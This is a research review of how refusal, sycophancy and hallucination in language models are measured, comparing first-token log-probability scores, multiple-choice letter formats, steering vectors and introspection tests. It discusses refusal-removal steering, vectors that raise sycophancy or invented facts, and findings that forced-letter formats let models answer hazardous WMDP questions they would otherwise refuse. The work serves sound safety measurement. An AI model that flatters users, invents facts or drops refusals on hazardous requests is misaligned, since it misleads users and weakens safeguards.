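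Arditi and colleagues also used the score to filter their data. They discarded harmful instructions with a score below zero and harmless ones with a score above zero. This makes sense for their purpose, since they were studying how to remove refusals and needed harmful instructions that the model would refuse. But the filter also removes any harmful instruction that the model would have refused in unusual words, so the remaining data cannot be used to measure how often the score misses a refusal.

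A study from June 2026 compared a similar score with actual replies. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, wanted to know how individual training examples affect refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They measured refusal by the log-probability that a reply opens with "I can't", which takes three tokens:

log p("I can't") = log p("I") + log p("can" | "I") + log p("'t" | "I can")

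The metric adds up the probabilities of two versions of the phrase, with different apostrophe characters. Including the third token keeps "I can help with that" from counting as a refusal.

Habibi and colleagues then had the model reply to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance, using a language model and human review. The model refused 3,516 prompts, or 32%. It complied with 37.3% of the harmful ones, so the type of prompt would have been a poor guide to its behaviour. They report three figures:

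- The human and the machine labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.934 on 100 replies.
- The phrase "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals.
- The score had an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample.

Kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance, and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the 100 replies had the same mix of refusals and compliance as the full set, two labellers who guessed in those proportions would agree about 56% of the time. A kappa of 0.934 would then mean they agreed on about 97 replies. This is strong agreement about the labels, but only the other two figures concern the token score, and they seem to support different conclusions.

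### How 88% and 0.764 can both be true

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows what happens as a threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest: it plots the share of refusals above the threshold against the share of compliant replies above it. The area under the curve has a simpler interpretation. Pick one refused prompt and one answered prompt at random. The AUROC is the probability that the refused prompt has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

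AUROC = P(refused > answered) + ½ · P(refused = answered)

A score unrelated to refusal has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The score's AUROC of 0.764 means that it ranks a refusal and a non-refusal in the wrong order in nearly one pair in four.

The 88% describes only refusals. It would be the same if "I can't" were also a likely opening on every prompt the model answered. The AUROC depends on both refusals and other replies, so a score can cover most refusals and still separate the two groups poorly.

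Unusual wording alone does not explain the low AUROC. Suppose the 12% of refusals worded differently outrank a random answered prompt half the time, as chance would predict. If the other 88%, which use "I can't", always outranked it, the AUROC would be 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94. For the AUROC to be 0.764, they must outrank it only 80% of the time, because 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.764. So if the balanced sample had a similar mix of wordings, some answered prompts must have scored higher than some prompts that the model refused with "I can't".

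This can happen because the label describes one reply, while the score is a probability computed before the reply exists. On one prompt, "I can't" may have a probability of 40% and "Here is" 45%, so the model opens with "Here is". On another, "I can't" may have only 30% and still be the most likely opening. The first prompt then has the higher score, but the model refuses only the second.

Habibi and colleagues describe the log-probabilities as low even for prompts that the model refuses, but they also report that "I can't" has an average probability of 63.1% on harmful prompts. These statements can hardly both be true of the same measurement, and the AUROC may depend on which one is right.

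### The word that settles the refusal

Even when a model's refusals nearly always open with the same phrase, it may take several tokens to settle whether the model is refusing. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token. It refused 91 of 100 harmful requests, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". In that opening, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that settles the refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh. A score based on the first token therefore measures "I", which could also begin "I'm happy to help".

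The share of a model's refusals that a list of openings catches depends on the prompts as well as the model. Howard and colleagues also built a detector that compares the start of each reply with a list of refusal openings learned for that model. They tested it on 2,650 prompts, including harmless ones that look dangerous. The detector missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, although nearly all of that model's refusals began the same way when it was given the 100 harmful requests. Among newer models, it missed 9.8% of refusals from Qwen3.8-27B and 2.7% from Gemma-4-12B.

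Many of the missed refusals opened by disputing the request or by deflecting it, for example with "I'm here to provide factual information". Only 31 of 8,512 refusals across seven models opened as if to comply. In those 31, the refusal began after a median of 22 tokens, too late for any score based on the opening to detect.

The information needed to predict a refusal is often available before the model writes its first word. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt. In all seven models, it predicted whether the greedy reply would be a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.992. The weakness of a token score may therefore be the tokens it uses rather than the position where it is measured.

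Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) provide further evidence for this in *Do Stop Me Now*. They wanted to save computing costs by recognising routine replies early. They used the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at the first token of the reply, rather than choosing target tokens. They collected about 3,000 chats in four classes: refusals, replies to thanks, replies to greetings, and ordinary answers. They classified each chat by looking up the three chats with the most similar log-probabilities.

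The F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of refusals found with the share of predicted refusals that were correct, was at least 0.997 for five open-weight models. It was 0.987 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens. Two of the open-weight models were reasoning models, which normally write out their thoughts before answering. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking section into the prompt for these models so that the first token would belong to the answer.

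These figures look far better than an AUROC of 0.764, but they come from an easier task. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled a chat as a refusal if its last message came from a set of harmful requests or was modelled on one, regardless of how the model would have replied, so their classifier could succeed by recognising harmful requests. Two observations suggest that it picks up more than that. Harmless requests with missing material, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" without a sentence, had first-token probabilities close to those of the refusals, since a model can only reply that it is unable to help. And when a system prompt forbade the model to give a recipe for Black Forest cake, the first-token probabilities for that request moved towards those of the refusals. The request was the same with and without the ban, so its content cannot explain the change.

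A researcher who wants to study refusal for safety reasons would have to separate it from cases where the model truthfully says it can't do the task, and the first token may be much the same in both.

### When log-probabilities are the better measure

In some studies the written answer is the less reliable measure. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested whether models distinguish likely real-world events from unlikely ones. One pair of test sentences was "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They summed the log-probabilities of each sentence's tokens and counted the model as correct if the more plausible sentence had the higher total. Because the two sentences contain the same words, word frequency cannot decide the comparison.

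Kauf and colleagues used the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. Sentence log-probabilities gave the right answer for 71% to 82% of pairs like the one about the nanny, and for 91% to 97% in two easier sets. They then asked the models about plausibility directly, with four prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt. The instruction-tuned Mistral reached 84% on the nanny pairs when asked which of two sentences was more plausible, compared with 73% from its log-probabilities. But it fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when another prompt required a yes or no answer about one sentence at a time.

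The conflict with the multiple-choice studies is smaller than it looks, because the studies were trying to measure different things. Kauf and colleagues wanted to measure what a model has learned about the world, so a model's answer is a faulty measurement if the model has this knowledge but misreads the question. Wang, Ma and colleagues wanted to know what a user would be told. That is the written answer, including any mistakes, so a log-probability that disagrees with it is inaccurate for their purpose.

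For three of their four prompts, Kauf and colleagues compared the probabilities of answer tokens, "1" against "2" or "Yes" against "No", without having the model write a reply. Most of their evidence therefore shows that the log-probability of a whole sentence revealed knowledge that the log-probability of an answer token did not. It gives no reason to trust the log-probability of "I can't" over a written refusal. Log-probabilities may also reveal whether a model knows that a request is harmful, but a study of whether the model refuses has to look at the reply.

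### Why patched runs need their own validation

Suppose a researcher shows, on thousands of ordinary replies, that a high probability of "I can't" predicts refusal. The researcher then patches an activation, and the probability drops. To conclude that the model has become less likely to refuse, the researcher must assume that the patch did not change the relationship between the opening and the rest of the reply.

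On ordinary runs, the first token and the rest of the response are correlated because they have a common cause. Whatever makes the model refuse also makes it likely to open with "I can't". A patch may act on this common cause and change both the score and the behaviour, but it may also act only on the choice of opening words, which changes the score without changing the behaviour.

The location of the patch affects which of these is more likely. As a model writes a reply, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to each new token. A head can only use what earlier layers have computed. If a researcher overwrites the final layer's output at the last token of the prompt, the patch can change the first word of the reply, but no attention head comes after it to pass the change on. The model computes the rest of the reply from unpatched activations and the new first word.

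In an invented example, a model opens its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I can't", "Sorry" or "Sure". It always refuses after "I can't" or "Sorry" and always helps after "Sure". A researcher patches a late activation from a harmless request into each harmful one.

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I can't" | 90% | 5% |
| Probability of "Sorry" | 5% | 90% |
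| Probability of "Sure" | 5% | 5% |
| Log-odds of "I can't" | 2.2 | −2.9 |
| Refusal rate | 95% | 95% |

If the log-odds are −4 on the harmless requests, the patch has moved the score more than 80% of the way from the harmful level to the harmless one. The model still refuses exactly as often as before and only apologises first, but a map of components would show this activation as a major cause of refusal.

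Adding "Sorry" to the target tokens would solve the problem in this example, since the two openings have a combined probability of 95% in both columns. But the researcher would have to know about "Sorry" in advance, and another patch might produce "Unfortunately". A score based on the first token can also fail to detect a real change, as it would if a patch to Qwen2.5-7B turned "I'm sorry, but I cannot" into "I'm sorry, but I need more details".

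Raising the sampling temperature produces a result close to the invented example. Researchers divide all logits by the temperature before the softmax, so higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. Howard and colleagues sampled 10,190 replies from Qwen2.5-7B at each of three temperatures, using harmful requests that it refuses under greedy decoding. Between temperatures of 1 and 2, the share of replies that began with a listed refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, while the share that were refusals of any kind fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. Changing the temperature is a cruder intervention than patching, but it shows that the wording of refusals can change considerably while the refusal rate stays almost the same.

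Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. They began every refusal with "I can't provide this." to match their score, the average probability of "I can't". They then measured the model's behaviour with this score and with a judge model that labelled generated replies of up to 30 tokens. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply the following rates.

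| | Original, token score | Original, judge | Fine-tuned, token score | Fine-tuned, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 63% | 74% | 98% | 97% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts | 1% | 4% | 30% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.2% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model more accurate according to the token score but less accurate according to the judge. By both measures, the model now refuses more prompts of every kind. The token score underestimated refusals of harmful prompts by 11 points in the original model but not in the fine-tuned one, probably because the training taught the model to refuse using the words that the score counts. If so, part of the apparent improvement is a change in wording.

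The evidence is limited. Habibi and colleagues computed the token score on 5,000 prompts but used the judge on only 200 of them, so the drop in accuracy amounts to 11 replies. They also trained each version of the model only once. Still, the result illustrates how a score validated on the original model can stop being valid when the model changes.

Arditi and colleagues took two precautions against this problem. They excluded steering vectors from the last fifth of a model's layers, because a vector there could simply prevent the model from writing "I" or "As". They also used the token score only to filter their data and to choose among candidate vectors. For their main results, they generated replies of up to 512 tokens, searched them for typical refusal phrases, and had a separate model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, judge whether the content was harmful. The phrase search, like the token score,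 can miss refusals in unusual words, but the harmfulness rating does not depend on how refusals are worded.

Patching experiments can also use the first-token score for every patch and full replies for only a few. Scoring 1,000 patches on 100 prompts takes 100,000 runs of the model. Generating a 300-token reply each time would take 30 million runs, but doing so for only 20 of the patches takes 600,000. Those 20 should include patches that barely moved the score, because a patch could stop refusals without changing the opening. The researcher can then compare the change in score with the change in refusal rate for each patch. An AUROC from ordinary runs cannot replace this comparison, because it ranks different prompts against each other, whereas patching compares the same prompt with and without the patch.

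## Does choosing a letter measure the same behaviour as writing an answer?

Researchers who study sycophancy or refusal usually want to know what a model does when it writes sentences, but a forced-choice format asks it to answer with one of a few given labels, such as A or B. Although this avoids having to predict a long reply from its first token, because the label is the whole reply, the format can change the behaviour. For example, a model may pick a letter when it would have declined the same question in a written reply. A steering vector or a patch can also change which letter the model outputs without changing what it would write.

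### The same questions with and without options

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared the two formats on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the open-ended version, they removed the options and rephrased the 830 questions that depended on them. They tested two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Llama answered each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, and they identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. In the multiple-choice version, they counted a refusal whenever the most probable next token was not one of the four letters.

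The models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even those they refused most of the time when they had to write an answer. They chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on questions they never refused. This affects a minority of the questions, since the reported counts imply that Llama refused about 10% of the time when writing answers and Qwen 1.3%.

The result is a reason not to treat WMDP scores as evidence about refusal. The scores can still be used to test knowledge, because a correct letter is evidence that the model knows the answer. If a researcher patched activations on these questions and scored the letters, the resulting map would show how the model retrieves and selects an answer, but not whether it would give that answer to a user.

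Epifantsev and colleagues traced most of the effect to the instruction to reply with a letter only. They used the probability of "I" as their refusal score, since "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. On questions that Llama usually refused, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained the options without the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the right letter to about 0.75.

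A model that follows an instruction to output only a letter will give "I" a low probability whatever happens inside it, so a token that is a good sign of refusal in written answers may be a poor one when the model chooses a letter. Finding out whether the format affects refusal itself requires examining how the model arrives at the letter.

### How a model turns an answer into a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to find the right answer and then the label that goes with it, a step called symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates this step with a task that requires no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. All the models tested produced the right colour every time when they could write the word, but some did badly on the same questions when they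 had to give the letter.

To locate symbol binding, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between two versions of the same question, one with the right answer as option A and the other with it as option B. They replaced the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the scores of all four letters. They examined three models that handled the format well: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct.

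In each model, one to three layers determined the letter, mainly through their attention heads. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching the output of layer 24 was enough to switch the prediction to the other letter. Later layers raised the chosen letter's logit without reversing the choice, and a few attention heads produced most of the increase.

The process is less direct when the labels are unusual. With options labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and the small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D in their intermediate layers, and switched to the labels in the prompt only near the end. These models therefore have some bias towards the familiar letters, even when those letters are not among the options.

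The two prompts in this experiment have the same answer, "yellow", and differ only in its letter, so the patches can only show how the model picks the letter. In a study of sycophancy, the clean and corrupted prompts would normally differ in both the answer and its letter, with the model outputting A to agree with the user in one and B to disagree in the other. Patching a layer like Olmo's layer 24 would then carry over the letter and fully recover the logit difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that the layer controls sycophancy.

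### Does choosing a letter suppress refusal?

Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the same two stages on the WMDP questions. They used a tuned lens, a small map trained for each layer to convert its activations into a prediction of the next token. This shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the right letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model refused the question in words. The probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. In the open-ended format, the refusal token's probability rose gradually from about layer 11 in Llama, and rose further for questions the model often refused.

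They also measured the cosine similarity between the activations and a refusal direction, which is a difference of averages like the steering vectors of Arditi and colleagues. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The results at layer 11 for the questions that Llama usually refused were as follows.

| Prompts | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
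|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, for reference | about 0.03 |
| WMDP questions, multiple choice | about 0.035 |
| WMDP questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful prompts, for reference | about 0.34 |

The cosine similarity was about three times as high in the open format as under multiple choice, and it increased with how often the model refused the question only in the open format. This is better evidence than the refusal token because it does not depend on which words the instructions allow. But cosine similarity divides by the length of the activation vector, so a list of options in the prompt could lower it by adding unrelated content to the vector, without changing the refusal component. Comparing the refusal components without dividing by the length would rule this out.

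In the last test, Epifantsev and colleagues ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each adds directly to the logits of the four letters, then disabled the top ten. On questions that Llama usually refused in words and answered correctly by letter, the probability of the right letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the probability of the refusal token rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed neither figure much. They conclude that selecting a letter competes with refusal.

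Disabling the heads could also have produced these figures without changing the model's tendency to refuse. Probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the letters raises the probability of everything else. Suppose the four letters together had 97% of the probability at first. If disabling the heads lowered all four of their logits by 2.1 and left every other logit alone, the right letter would fall from 0.77 to about 0.64 and the refusal token would rise from 0.007 to about 0.05, which are the observed values. The random-head control fits both readings, because random heads do not raise the letters' logits.

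The location of the heads supports the weaker reading. Most of them are in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter's probability jumps. They probably belong to the later stage that Wiegreffe and colleagues describe, in which the model amplifies a letter it has already chosen. Comparing the raw logit of the refusal token before and after would help decide between the two readings.

The evidence is weaker in Qwen. Its similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero in both formats, and the comparison used only 67 refused questions. Disabling the letter heads had less effect on the letter and did not restore the refusal token. There is therefore good evidence that the format changes what both models do, but the suppressed-refusal explanation rests on one model with 8 billion parameters.

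### Separating the letter from the behaviour

Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector from prompts in which the sycophantic answer is always option B, printed in the second row. Steering raises the logit of B relative to A. The vector may increase the probability of the sycophantic answer, the letter B or whichever option is in the second row. The researcher cannot determine which from the original prompts, because all three always occur together.

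To separate them, the researcher leaves the vector unchanged and rearranges the options in the test questions. Printing option B above option A in some prompts lets the letter and the row vary independently. The score is always the logit of the sycophantic answer's current letter minus the logit of the other letter. If the three influences are additive, the four arrangements might give these results, which use invented numbers.

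| Letter and row of the sycophantic answer | Influences on the score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| B, second row | behaviour + letter + row | 3.0 |
| B, first row | behaviour + letter − row | 2.0 |
| A, second row | behaviour − letter + row | −1.0 |
| A, first row | behaviour − letter − row | −2.0 |

Averaging the four results cancels the effects of letter and row, leaving 0.5 for the behaviour. The B rows of the table average 2.5 and the A rows average −1.5, so the letter's effect is half the difference, or 2.0. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the row's effect. In the original arrangement, this vector appears to raise sycophancy by 3.0, but 2.5 of that comes from the letter and the row.

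Exchanging only the two answer texts compares the first line of the table with the last. The average of 3.0 and −2.0 is also 0.5, so these two arrangements are enough to isolate the behaviour. A researcher needs all four only to find out whether the letter or the row is responsible.

The same idea works for activation patching. For example, a model might agree with the user by outputting A on a clean prompt and disagree by outputting B on a corrupted prompt. The experimenter then swaps the answers in the corrupted prompt only, so that A means disagreeing and B means agreeing. A patch from the clean prompt will push the model towards B if it carries agreement. If it carries the letter instead, it will push the model towards A and the agreement score will fall.

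### Does steering follow the meaning or the letter?

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this test with three options. They used NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on the details. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They built each steering vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations between paired prompts. One prompt in each pair had the label to steer towards, and the other had the label to steer away from.

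In the prompts used to build the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The vectors come from activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to output C for the chef and A for the engineer. The difference between these activations can therefore contain both the idea of expected behaviour and a tendency to output C.

They then kept the vectors fixed and assigned the labels to different letters in the test questions. The table gives the change in the logit difference, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The letter column uses the logit difference between the two labels' original letters, and the meaning column uses the difference between their new letters.

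| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

In all five rearrangements, the score moved more towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning. In two of them, steering towards a label made the model less likely to choose it. The largest shift towards the meaning, 2.18, is in a row where taboo still has the letter A, so part of that shift would occur even if the vectors encoded only letters.

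The effects in the table are close to the sum of a meaning effect and a letter effect. Across all six assignments, each label is paired with each letter equally often, so the effects of the letters cancel when the meaning column is averaged, leaving 1.0. The effects of the meanings likewise cancel in the letter column, which averages 3.6. The sum of the two averages, 4.6, is almost exactly the effect under the original labels. On this estimate, a little over three quarters of the apparent success came from the letters and their rows.

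Gao and colleagues tested whether the new labels had confused the models and made them fall back on familiar letters. They asked the models which letter stood for which label and excluded the combinations of model and labels that failed. When they also repeated the analysis on cases that the unsteered model got right under all six assignments, the score still followed the letter more than the meaning.

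To separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the option's position in the list, they varied the order of the options and also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. This gave 108 arrangements for each vector. The models differed a good deal.

| Model | Shift towards the meaning | Shift towards the original letter or its counterpart | Shift towards the original row |
|---|---|---|---|
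| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Steering in Qwen mostly followed the meaning of the answers, though their letters and rows also had sizeable effects. In the other three models, the letter had the largest effect. New labels weakened the letter effect in all four models. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with digits. The vectors therefore encode something close to the literal letters, along with a weaker tendency that transfers to the corresponding label in another list.

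The letter effect was strongest in the later layers. Steering followed the meaning slightly more than the letter halfway through the models, but it clearly followed the letter more at three quarters of the depth. This fits the account of Wiegreffe and colleagues, since a vector taken after the model has chosen its letter will contain that choice.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the link by calculating which directions in the activations most affect the logit differences between the letters. The part of the steering vector along these directions made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but on its own it produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest produced 1.0%.

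Taking the vector from an earlier position did not solve the problem, because the new vector had little effect on either letters or meaning. Gao and colleagues extracted it at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options. The letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 in probability, and the effect on meaning, which was already small, fell from 0.017 to 0.007.

The result does not hold for every task. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, steering tended to follow the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements about actions, steering followed the meaning on average in every rearrangement. But for three of the four models, the vectors in that test came from layers near the middle, where the letter effect was also weak on NormBank, so the difference may be due to the layer as much as to the task.

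### What balancing the letters can fix

The natural remedy is to vary the labels while building the vector. Gao and colleagues made one vector under each of the six assignments and averaged them. Over the 108 arrangements, the effect of the balanced vectors followed the meaning more than the letter in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and followed the letter only slightly more in Mistral. Balancing reduced the effect on the usual score, which uses the original labels, from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected".

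Balancing removes the vector's average tendency towards a letter, but steering may still work better on some questions than on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They assigned the letters at random, so that A marked the desired answer as often as B. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the logit differences. They call the slope of this line steerability, and it is positive if the vector works as intended.

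Steerability still depended on which letter marked the desired answer. In a dataset about accepting correction, steering worked better when that letter was B, and in one about self-awareness it worked better when it was A. Where the answers were "yes" and "no", the models were generally easier to steer towards "yes". In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. The letter explained much of this variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

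The bias that Tan and colleagues found is in how much steering changes the scores, so correcting the baseline scores does not remove it. By contrast, if a model always gives A an extra logit of 1, that extra is present both before and after steering, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it. Reporting results separately for each letter at least makes the steering bias visible, whereas an average over balanced questions can hide that a vector works on only half of them.

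### Do the effects carry over to free text?

Even a vector that follows the meaning through every rearrangement has only passed a test of choosing from a list. Tan and colleagues name going beyond multiple choice as a task for later work. Gao and colleagues took this step with published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. (The hallucination vector is supposed to make the model invent facts or accept false premises.)

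Gao and colleagues had the models answer open questions with and without steering, which produced 918 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median score. On 180 replies, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human raters who did not know which replies came from steered models.

Averaged over the two models, steering raised hallucination by 1.60 points (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44) and sycophancy by 1.11 points (0.57 to 1.75). Refusal did not rise, with a change of −0.13 points (−0.54 to 0.18). The multiple-choice scores, given here as changes in the log-probability difference between the two letters, would have led to different conclusions.

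| Behaviour | Model | Change in letter score | Change in free text, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

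The letter scores for hallucination and refusal are nearly identical within each model, yet in the 13B model one vector changed the text substantially and the other did not. For sycophancy the letter score fell slightly while the text became more sycophantic. Someone who chose vectors by their letter scores would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the one for sycophancy. (The two figures for hallucination in free text average 1.5 rather than the reported 1.60, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.)

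The refusal vector changed the score but not what the models wrote, and a preference for particular letters cannot explain this. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the hallucination and refusal questions, the vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their effect and moved the score towards the intended answer whichever letter it had.

One possible reason is that the models already refused every request in the test, so steering could not increase refusal even if it could still raise the letter score. This would explain why, according to one of the three judges, steering changed refusal by exactly zero, with no variation.

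In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran a similar comparison on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength using one set of multiple-choice questions, then tested the vector on another. The vectors were reliable on this measure, raising the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

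In the free-text test, the models answered 24 prompts per behaviour, and one judge model scored the replies from 0 to 4. If the vectors worked, the scores would rise from left to right.

| Behaviour | Steered against the behaviour | No steering | Steered towards the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

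Only sycophancy responds to steering as intended. The refusal vector can reduce refusals but not increase them, and Gao and colleagues also found no increase in their experiment. Steering in either direction increases hallucination by the same amount.

The two studies' results on hallucination conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The only model both tested is Llama-2-7B-Chat, and for that model Gao and colleagues found an increase of just 0.29, which is compatible with no effect. Their pooled result comes mainly from the 13B model, which Raj did not test. The studies also set the strength of their vectors differently. Gao and colleagues followed the published settings, whereas Raj limited each vector's strength so that accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning would fall by no more than 3 percentage points. That limit may have left Raj's vectors too weak to produce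 a clear effect in text.

Raj's replies also contained slightly more hallucination when the vector pushed towards it, so the studies agree on that comparison. But hallucination also rose slightly when the vector pushed away from it, which counts against the vector having a specific effect. A likely explanation is that any disturbance makes a model more prone to error. Raj found other signs of general damage at these settings, including an average drop of 10 points on a test of school mathematics. Steering in both directions can reveal this kind of damage, which a comparison of positive steering with no steering would miss.

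Neither study settles the question for hallucination. Raj used few prompts and did not check the judge against human ratings. Raj also excluded 12 of the 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each never ended. Five of these sets came from steering Llama 3.1 towards hallucination, so the analysis left out some of the strangest output. Gao and colleagues validated their judges well but tested only two models, both from the same 2023 family. The evidence is more consistent for the other two behaviours. In both studies, steering towards sycophancy made free text more sycophantic, while steering towards refusal did not increase refusal.

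### Matching the claim to the test

Gao and colleagues summarise their advice by pairing each claim one might make about a steering vector with the evidence it requires.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The vector moves the target score | A change under the original labels, compared with random vectors of the same length |
| The change follows the meaning, the letter or the row | The same vector tested with new labels, letters and row orders, and at different layers and positions |
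| The vector acts selectively | Matched situations in which the model should respond differently |
| The vector controls what the model writes | Free text, evaluated separately from the multiple-choice scores |

The third line concerns a weakness that the other tests can miss. A vector that makes every behaviour look more "expected" would raise the score correctly for the chef but wrongly for the engineer. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering made their models better at telling such pairs apart. Compared with random vectors, the CAA vectors lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on how the models had to answer. The same vectors had produced the shift of 4.63 under the original labels.

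## Can an intervention raise the score for "yes" whatever the question?

A steering vector that makes the model more likely to answer "B" raises the score of any answer labelled B. Similarly, an intervention that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" raises the score of any claim phrased as a yes/no question. This is a particular problem in experiments that test whether models can detect changes to their own activations. The researcher changes the activations, asks the model whether it noticed a change, and counts "yes" as correct. A change that makes "yes" more likely after every question then looks like successful detection.

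### The injected-thought experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. The experiment uses a concept vector, a steering vector for a single concept. To make one for "dust", a researcher records the model's activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracts the average activations for the same request about unrelated words. The researcher injects the concept by adding this vector to the residual stream. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its neural activity, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

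The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials and almost never reported a thought when there was none. Researchers call this ability introspection, which here means only that a model's report about its internal state depends on that state.

Lindsey assessed written answers. Other researchers measure smaller effects by subtracting the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes" at the start of the reply.

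### Subtracting a control question

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) applied this score to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the prompt, they gave the model a neutral sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. They scaled each concept vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength from 1 to 5, and added it at the sentence's tokens. They tested all 40 combinations of eight layers and five strengths, each with ten concepts and ten sentences.

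Without an injection, the score was −3.96, so "NO" was about 52 times as probable as "YES". Injecting at layer 0 with a strength of 5 raised the score by 3.19. Relative to the baseline, detection was 97.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

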